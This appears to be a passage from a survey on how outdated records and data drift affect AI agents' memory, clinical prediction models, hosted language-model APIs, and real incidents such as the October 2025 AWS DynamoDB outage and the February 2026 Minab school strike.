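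*VAIL* (2026) also checks records at the time of use. As Ren and Zhang describe it, the system attaches an executable test to every memory record and runs it each time, on the principle that an agent may inspect a record it finds but should not rely on it before testing it. Ren and Zhang's own method can skip a check that would take more work than solving the task again. They compared the two policies on 100 tasks, using a version of their method with mandatory certificates as a stand-in for *VAIL*. Success in the edited world was 71.0% with mandatory checks and 71.7% with the standard certificates, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Nearly all the checks took little work, so being able to skip one made no practical difference.

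According to Ren and Zhang, *WK-Drift* (2026) gives the agent a structured description of each change, so the agent does not have to detect it, and then tests whether the agent updates its saved procedures. In this benchmark, outdated procedures could be worse than having no memory. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) likewise distinguishes relevance from validity, since a saved procedure can suit the type of task but rely on an assumption that no longer holds.

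*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies which of an agent's saved notes a new piece of information affects. Suppose a saved note lists a hotel as available, a recommendation rests on that note, and a booking plan uses the recommendation. The agent then learns that the hotel is full. PACMI marks the availability note as superseded, the recommendation as needing verification, and the plan as a historical record. Unrelated notes stay active, even if their wording is similar. PACMI deletes nothing, so the agent can still answer questions about the past.

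The researchers tested PACMI and other methods on 100 cases with three questions each. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, and the best of the other methods, modelled on the memory system A-MEM, made 29. The whole difference came from questions with an outdated premise. PACMI has a separate step that checks for such premises, and without it accuracy fell from 99% to 83%. When PACMI stopped passing changes from one note to the next, errors rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had just six old notes, so the model usually saw the new fact anyway.

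PACMI also had an advantage because the benchmark supplied the links between notes, which the system would have to infer in a real memory. Still, the test showed a clear risk in overwriting notes. A method that rewrote old notes in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past, while PACMI answered all of them.

The ranking of memory methods changed from one test to another. In *STALE*, CUPMem scored 68.0% and A-MEM 5.1%. In the *PACMI* experiment, an adaptation of CUPMem scored 80% and an adaptation of A-MEM 90%. The tests used different answering models, and the evidence in *STALE* was hidden in a long history, while the *PACMI* experiment had six short notes. Neither result is good evidence for how the methods would rank in a third setting.

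Ren and Zhang object that PACMI does nothing when no news arrives. They did not run PACMI itself. Their stand-in, a memory that never updates its first note, scored 21.3% in the edited world, which illustrates the objection but is little evidence about PACMI itself. Checking a note at use does not depend on news arriving, but it needs a source that the agent can query. The assistant can look up a phone number's owner, but no database records that the user has broken a leg. An agent that keeps both kinds of notes would need live checks for the phone number and a way to work through the consequences of what the user tells it about the leg.

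Agents can also recheck notes before they need them. In *ERRAND* (2026), a small agent starts with 26 notes about a simulated world in which paths close and prices change without notice, and it can use only a fixed number of actions per hundred steps to check them. Checking made the agent more successful, partly because the notes it used were more accurate and partly because it avoided outdated ones.

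### Outdated maps and visible contradictions

In StaleWorld, an agent that trusted its notes saw nothing that contradicted them. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave agents both old notes and an accurate view of the present. An agent crosses a grid of 64 squares, which are either safe ice or deadly holes, and has one note about each square. Before it starts, the researchers turn some ice into holes and some holes into ice. The agent sees the whole current grid at every step.

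The table shows how often agents died when clusters of squares had changed, which made about 14% of the notes wrong. All of these agents read the current grid as text. In the "one self-check" condition, the model reviewed all its notes at once before setting out and removed those that conflicted with the grid. In the "batched check" condition, it did this in batches of ten notes. Each figure comes from 250 attempts.

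| Model | No notes | All old notes | One self-check | Batched check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 66.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 34.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With old notes, GPT-4o's fatal attempts lasted 8.5 steps on average, and its successful ones took 14.5. It tended to walk straight into a hole that its notes listed as ice. The current grid already showed everything the agent needed, so the notes could only repeat or contradict it. The experiment therefore measures how easily old notes mislead an agent and understates the value of memory for a robot that cannot see the next room.

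Removing outdated notes worked only if the model could read the current grid correctly. When the grid came as text, four of the six models tested identified outdated notes with an average F1 score above 0.88. When the same grid came as an image, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but GPT-4o's score dropped sharply and GLM-5.1's fell to 0.067. GLM-5.1 marked notes that recorded a square as safe as outdated at nearly the same rate whether the square was still ice (5.0%) or had become a hole (4.5%), and its written explanations contained no sign of doubt.

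In the text version, GPT-4o still died in some attempts when given the correct list of outdated notes, and it did no better than with its own batched check. In some attempts, it had already removed the outdated note and the grid clearly showed the hole, but it stepped onto that square anyway.

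## Records of deployed models as their data changed

Records of deployed systems capture real shifts and delays, but they lack a control group and a full set of outcomes. For example, nobody can observe a hospital in the spring of 2020 without the pandemic. The recorded outcomes may also depend on what staff did after reading the prediction.

Many researchers train a model on old patient records and then test it on records from each later year in order. The drift in such a replay is real, but no doctor acted on the predictions, so a replay can't show how using a model changes its data.

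### The Epic sepsis model before and during the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Its AUC was 0.63, meaning it scored a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time. Epic had reported much better results. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

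These stays date from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic. They show that the model worked poorly at a new site but give no evidence that it had become worse there. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several causes of the poor performance, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests of the same model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

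In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the decision to spurious alerts after COVID-19 altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, an example of concept drift. One of these researchers chaired the committee that made the decision.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted a sepsis model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, and aligned the counts to the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

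| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The rise in the last column is partly due to hospitals cancelling routine operations, which left them with patients who were sicker on average. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43% in the six weeks around the first case, even though there were a third fewer patients. Staff therefore had more alerts to handle, but the researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the extra alerts were false.

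Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had complained about them. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had already risen from 9% to 15% in the second week. A daily count of alerts, which requires no labels, might have warned the committee a week or more earlier.

### Models that still rank patients well but misstate their risk

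The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. If the model overstates every patient's risk by half, the ranking doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same even though the calibration is poor. Poor calibration matters when doctors act at a fixed level of risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a biopsy for anyone whose risk of serious prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overstates risk, many men have a biopsy they don't need.

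In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues trained seven models to predict which patients would develop a kidney injury in hospital. They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals for training and tested the models on each of the next nine years. The models' AUCs stayed at roughly 0.75, but all seven came to overstate the risk. The injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that kept predicting the 2003 rate would have overstated the average risk by about 24%. The error kept growing for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction to the falling injury rate, and the differences between types of model to changes in how the predictors related to injury.

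EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. The predictions rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Surgeons may have accepted these riskier patients because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. A monitor that tracked only inputs or predictions would have shown rising risk even though the death rate was falling.

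In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in daily use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody altered the models or their alert thresholds during that time. The table gives figures from before launch, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

| System | Typical wait for outcomes | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
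| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes, from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71, if the predicted odds for one patient are ten times another's, the true ratio is about five. In the first two systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months while the AUC had hardly changed. The system that reads scans fits this pattern less well, since its AUC had already dropped by 0.03.

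Kopanitsa also looked for early signs of poor calibration that can be measured before outcomes are known. Calibration was worse in periods when more inputs were missing at the time of prediction, for instance because a laboratory result was still pending. In all four systems, this association was much stronger than the one between calibration and changes in patient demographics. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately but waits up to eight weeks for a diagnosis. However, all four systems were in one organisation, and an association does not show that repairing the data feed would restore calibration. The method of Leest and colleagues, which deletes the same inputs from old cases with known outcomes, could test that.

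Worse calibration does not always matter in practice. If a doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk is above 10%, a prediction that moves from 40% to 30% does not change the decision. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at several hospitals. Their AUCs were stable over time. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but this did not reduce the models' clinical usefulness as measured by decision curve analysis, which weighs the patients a model helps to treat correctly against those it sends for unnecessary treatment.

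### Drift detectors on hospital data

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Ontario before and after COVID-19 arrived. A classifier checked each image for 14 conditions. A drift detector compared old and new images by the maximum mean discrepancy, using both a compressed version of each image and the classifier's outputs. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each time with a delay, while the classifier's AUC barely changed.

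Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to find drift. An operator could equally conclude that the drift was harmless, but the AUC was an average over all 14 conditions, which could hide a change in one of them. In another test, the researchers found that averages moved by less than 3% while the scores for single conditions changed more. A new disease that is not among the 14 also cannot lower the AUC, even if the classifier calls every patient who has it normal. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) discusses what a hospital should do when monitors of images and monitors of outputs disagree.

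Sample size accounts for much of the delay in practice. When the researchers artificially raised the proportion of men, they could detect a 40% increase with samples of 4,000 images, but results from samples of 500 never came close to significance. A large provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one needs months. Sensitivity also varied by age group, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The detector could pick up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those over 65. The researchers did not correct for repeated testing, so some alarms in a long record would occur by chance.

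Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on records from 2010–2018, then ran it on records from 2019 and 2020 as if it were in use. Over a moving 14-day window, their shift detector applied the maximum mean discrepancy to the model's outputs, the approach that Lipton and colleagues proposed for label shift.

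The length of the window affected what the detector found, since averaging over a long period can hide a brief change. When the researchers compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data, they found no shift, but the 14-day windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

The detector found no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version. It did find one at another hospital, where doctors began ordering different numbers of two other blood tests. That shift harmed performance, lowering the AUC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease and, after one of the changes, by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but those trained at community hospitals did less well at academic ones.

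### What retraining achieved

Subasri and colleagues compared three policies in their replay: leaving the model unchanged, retraining it at fixed intervals, and retraining it after the detector raised an alarm. Retraining after alarms worked best. The best settings used data from the previous 60 days, which allowed for the time hospitals need to record outcomes. Training for longer made the model lose older patterns that still held.

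The article reports that retraining raised AUC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. The size of this gain is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. Because AUC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have needed an AUC of 0.56 or less, but the largest fall the article reports for any group of patients is 0.26. The researchers also appear to have chosen the settings in the same replay they used to measure the gain, which favours retraining.

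Another replay showed a smaller decline. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the old model missed about one more case than it would have in its own period and raised about seven more false alarms. The researchers also adapted a model to 1,500 recent patients without using their outcomes. The adapted model missed about as many cases as a model simply trained on data up to 2016.

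Which updating method is used may matter less than whether the model is updated at all. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites a comparison on EuroSCORE in which many updating methods gave similar improvements. Davis and colleagues recommend updating when performance changes quickly, instead of once every year or two.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 visits to four health systems, while the first version ran silently on the same patients.

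| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest site | 0.65, 0.84 | 0.82, 0.92 |
| Share of alerted visits with sepsis, at the threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site. Epic had added local tuning, but it had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier design flaws, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from fresher, local data. Local checks are still necessary, because the score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

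### When an alert changes the outcome

A useful alert can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis, and 30 of them would develop it without treatment. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 15 cases, the records contain 15 cases where the model predicted 30, so the model appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without treatment.

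In this case of performative prediction, retraining on those records could harm patients. The new model would learn that such patients have a 15% risk and might stop raising alerts for them, although their risk was that low only because of the alerts.

Alerts can also cause patients without sepsis to be counted as cases. In the 2026 Epic study, part of the definition of sepsis was that a clinician had ordered a body fluid culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both as a precaution, the patient meets that part of the definition even without an infection, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

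Some of the drift in Kopanitsa's study may come from such feedback. Calibration worsened most in the two systems that sent staff alerts or lists of high-risk patients, and their predicted risks also became the most inflated. But the share of patients with a bad outcome barely changed in either system, which is evidence against a large preventive effect.

Several remedies address part of the problem:

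- **Silent running before launch.** Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a hospital first run a new model without showing its output to clinicians. The outcomes are then free of the model's influence, but only until the launch.
- **Running the old model silently beside the new one.** This lets a hospital compare both on the same patients, as the four health systems did. The outcomes still reflect treatment that the new model's alerts prompted.
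- **Scoring against the moment when clinicians first suspected sepsis.** Wong and colleagues took the earliest order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test as that moment and ignored later predictions. The AUC of the second version fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and at the threshold that caught 60% of cases its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the site. This denies the model credit for repeating what doctors already suspected, but it cannot recover the cases that treatment prevented.

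A hospital can also compare the rate of sepsis before and after launch. The rate stayed in line with past rates at all four health systems, so the alerts probably had little net effect on the number of recorded cases. They could still have prevented some cases while a similar number were recorded only because of an alert. Withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients would provide a control group, but a hospital would have to justify keeping a warning from those patients' clinicians.

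### Ageing models outside medicine

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, report that models got worse with age in 91% of 128 cases, each pairing one of four types of model with one of 32 datasets. The figure doesn't measure how many deployed models fail or how much accuracy drops.

For each combination, the researchers ran 20,000 simulated deployments. They trained the model on one year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date, and calculated:

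relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error just after training

A relative error of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. The datasets cover only four subjects: flight delays at US airports (fifteen datasets), share prices (eleven), waiting times at outpatient clinics (four), and the weather in Basel (two). A problem common to all the airports would therefore count fifteen times.

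The way the models aged is more informative than the 91% figure. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. Some models kept a good median error while their worst errors grew, which monitoring only averages would miss. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone cannot explain ageing or determine when to retrain. The claim about retraining is supported by the first example, since the same drift harmed only one of the two models. The claim about ageing is less certain because, although the researchers excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome, the relation between inputs and outcomes could still have changed slowly.

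Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza levels from people's web searches, is a well-known example of a system affected by abrupt change. Finlayson and colleagues list it among systems that failed during unexpected events, because it did not capture the swine flu epidemic.

### When the supplier changes the model

All the models above stayed the same while the world changed. When a company uses a language model over the internet, the supplier can change the model while the company's requests stay the same. This is easier to study, because a tester can choose questions with known answers and send them on two dates.

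*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one task, the models were told to think step by step and decide whether a number was prime. The test used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its steps. Its answers averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in March, and it called about 99% of the numbers composite.

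Many readers took the first version of the paper, which tested only primes, as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They argue that a model's capabilities come mostly from its long and expensive initial training, which suppliers do not repeat. Cheaper later training often changes its behaviour, meaning which capabilities it displays in response to a given prompt. They tested both versions on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". On a test of only primes, this change looks like a severe loss of capability.

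The later test with both kinds of number does not settle the dispute. The March version scored 84%, whereas always answering "prime" would have scored 50%. But it may have recognised easy composites and guessed the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor had used only composites without small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 82% of composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that spotted those factors and called everything else prime would score about 91%. The March version's written steps often listed the divisors to try without showing any division.

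The two sides agree that a prompt that worked in March could fail in June, and that a program relying on it could then break. In the code test, for example, the June version of GPT-4 more often added text around its code, so fewer answers ran without editing, although the code itself may have been just as good.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often such changes occur by checking 189 hosted endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) every hour for more than four months. Each check asked for a single word fragment and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible choices. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints (about 15%), from 7 of the 10 providers. Without confirmation from the providers, they counted only shifts that were large both in absolute terms and compared with the endpoint's usual variation. A shift in these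 probabilities shows that something changed, but not whether answers got better or worse.

Many endpoints do not return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods of that kind. The researchers tested it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. Both methods track the model behind an endpoint, so neither would detect that an agent using that model had started acting on outdated records.

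A customer can avoid unexpected model changes by requesting a dated version, if the supplier offers one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine had dated or numbered versions, but only five documented how to keep using a fixed one, and only two published a full list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering requests was the one described in the safety tests. The study measured disclosure, so it does not show that any supplier had substituted a different model.

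*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers treat a new model version like any other software update. An automatic gate runs performance and safety tests and, if any fail, blocks the update until someone has reviewed the failures. The gate can hold back a new version only while the supplier still offers the old one, and in 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions for just a few months.

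## Incidents in which outdated or incomplete information led to action

In the clearest incident of a live system acting on outdated information, an ordinary program with no AI changed some network addresses. The company that ran it published the sequence of events.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents to other companies and also uses itself. Programs reach it through an endpoint, a fixed name that the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into the numerical addresses of working machines. Late on 19 October 2025, DNS stopped returning any addresses for the endpoint in Northern Virginia.

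AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to two kinds of program. The Planner monitors the machines that distribute incoming traffic and regularly writes a new plan assigning them to endpoints. Enactors put the plan into effect. Three of them run independently in separate zones, so that if one fails, the others can continue.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the plan last applied. It then works through the endpoints, retrying whenever another Enactor is updating the same one. This is usually quick, but that night it went as follows (the plan numbers are invented):

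1. Enactor A picks up plan 10. Plan 9 is in force, so the check passes.
2. A has to retry several endpoints and falls far behind. The Planner meanwhile writes many newer plans.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 50 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
4. B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same time, A reaches the main DynamoDB endpoint and writes plan 10 over plan 50. Its check is out of date by now, but A does not repeat it.
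6. B's clean-up deletes plan 10 because it is many generations old. The endpoint now has no addresses.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

Each update was a transaction, so no endpoint could end up with a mixture of two plans. But A checked whether its plan was newer before the transaction began, not during it. A conditional write would have fixed this by making the check part of the update. The clean-up assumed that old plans were no longer in use. Plan 10 was old, but A had just put it back into use. Checking whether a plan was active before deleting it would have prevented the empty endpoint, but not the return to an old plan.

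The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had identified the DNS fault by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25, but some customers could not connect until 2:40, when the last cached DNS records expired.

Other services took until the following afternoon to recover, partly because more programs acted on wrong information. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one and needed DynamoDB to maintain the leases. As leases expired, Amazon's software stopped counting those servers as available. After DynamoDB recovered, customers requesting new virtual machines got "insufficient capacity" errors, although virtual machines already running on those servers were unaffected. Setting up new leases then took so long that they expired before the work was finished. Engineers had to slow down incoming requests and restart parts of the system.

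Later that morning, an automatic health check began testing new machines before their network settings had arrived. When healthy machines failed the test, the software removed them from service. It returned them when they passed the next test. Customers started getting connection errors at 5:30 a.m., and Amazon's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36, engineers turned off the automatic failover, which returned the healthy machines to service.

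Amazon's customer support site was designed to bypass a subsystem with account data if that subsystem stopped responding. Instead, the subsystem responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Language models given a faulty calculator had the same difficulty because the tool failed silently.

AWS's report is strong evidence for the order of events, because AWS had the logs and was admitting a fault in its own software. The report leaves out why Enactor A was so slow, how long the delay lasted, and whether a delayed Enactor had ever overwritten a newer plan without anyone noticing. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which reduces the damage from a wrong check but does not make the checks more accurate.

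### The strike on a school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab while children were inside. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the school building as a military target.

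The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, and the school gained three public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. The military record had therefore been wrong for roughly ten years.

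CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, instead testified to Congress that the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. The Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, places the school inside the same walled compound as the base but separated from it by a fence.

One analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete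 Hegseth that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target (Kaine, 2026).

Repeated reviews can make a record seem fresher than it is, because the last review date shows when somebody approved the entry, which may be long after anybody examined the place itself. The freshness gap should start from the date somebody last examined the place.

凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report that relays US media, mentions commercial images from 2018 that already showed the school's bright walls and football pitch. According to The Decoder, the images used for the strike were seven years old. If both reports are right, the images used for the strike may already have shown a school, and newer ones might not have been necessary.

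The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected sites such as hospitals and schools. Wes Bryant, a former official in the office that updated them, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was outdated and that updates stopped when Hegseth cut the office's staff.

### Warnings and checks before the strike

Several checks should have caught the error. According to The New York Times, officers should verify a target with recent imagery from another agency when the Defense Intelligence Agency's data are old. An optional procedure, target vetting, tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone started it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that people normally review each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite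 images if they notice an anomaly. A reviewer who trusts the old label and hasn't seen an older image has little reason to request that comparison.

CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database alerts in the targeting software, which warned that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*, quotes that report as saying the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". In a later CNN report, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two sources say that commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school in Minab. CENTCOM did not respond when The New Arab asked about the claims for *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly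 Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

If CNN's sources are right, the software identified the data as old. But this kind of alert is only advisory, so a commander in a hurry can proceed anyway. It also shows how old an entry is, but not whether it is wrong. The New Arab reports that analysts were unable to update everything before the strikes began. Nobody has published how many entries carried the warning. If most did, the warning would have been little help in deciding which to check first.

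That would not have justified ignoring it. Under the rule described earlier for when to check, even a small chance that a record has expired warrants a check if acting on it could kill people who are not the intended target. A stricter design would have removed every old entry from the strike list until somebody confirmed it, which would have left fewer targets on the first day. A check could have been quick here, since Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that even Iranian business listings included the school.

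### The disputed role of AI at Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program for planning strikes. It can suggest targets and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. According to 凤凰网, US officials said that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent entries in the basic intelligence about targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, some staff were relying on Maven for a check that nobody had assigned to it.

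The same kind of misunderstanding happened in 1999, before Maven. The CIA gave the US military targeting data based on outdated maps, and military planners assumed the agency had verified the site. The resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people.

Accounts of AI's part in the Minab strike conflict:

- **Unlikely cause.** Officials told The New York Times in March that the error probably did not come from new technology and was more likely a human mistake.
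- **Human analysts at fault.** Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say that the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades. They describe AI as mainly a tool for finding unknown or moving targets.
- **An AI-generated list.** The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, but also describes the site as an addition to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.
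- **Overreliance on AI.** According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date images and too much reliance on AI.

Some of these accounts are compatible, since people can rely too much on software to find errors even if the software did not choose the target. The accounts conflict over the target list. Analysts had catalogued the fixed site years earlier, so finding it did not require an AI system, which favours Albergotti's version. But The Decoder also reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, and no public document shows whether the school was among them.

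In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports former officials' view that AI systems in the war mostly worked as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. This fits the reported rush at the start of the war, but it is not evidence about the school in particular.

CENTCOM and Palantir have since changed Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes that let the software reassess intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database by itself, so an error it flags will stay there until a person changes the entry.

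### The death toll and the unpublished findings

The number of deaths is also in dispute. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that records civilian harm, matched names from many sources and reconstructed family trees. It also reports a revised count that Minab County's prosecutor announced in April.

| Source of the count | Deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |
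| Iranian officials in March, in The New York Times | At least 175 | Most of them |
| Minab prosecutor, in Airwars | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, from names | At least 157 | At least 123 |

Part of the difference may come from the number 168, which the prosecutor treated as an earlier total for everyone killed but other reports give as the number of children. Airwars's count is the easiest to check because the group lists the victims by name, though it has revised its figures and its record still contains an earlier minimum of 152 deaths.

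The Pentagon's investigation has been slow to reach the public. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, and CENTCOM then held on to it. Cohen's sources say that by early July nobody had ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. In mid-October, according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until at least after the 3 November elections. Crust News is a small, partisan outlet, so its summary is less reliable than Bloomberg's own text would be.

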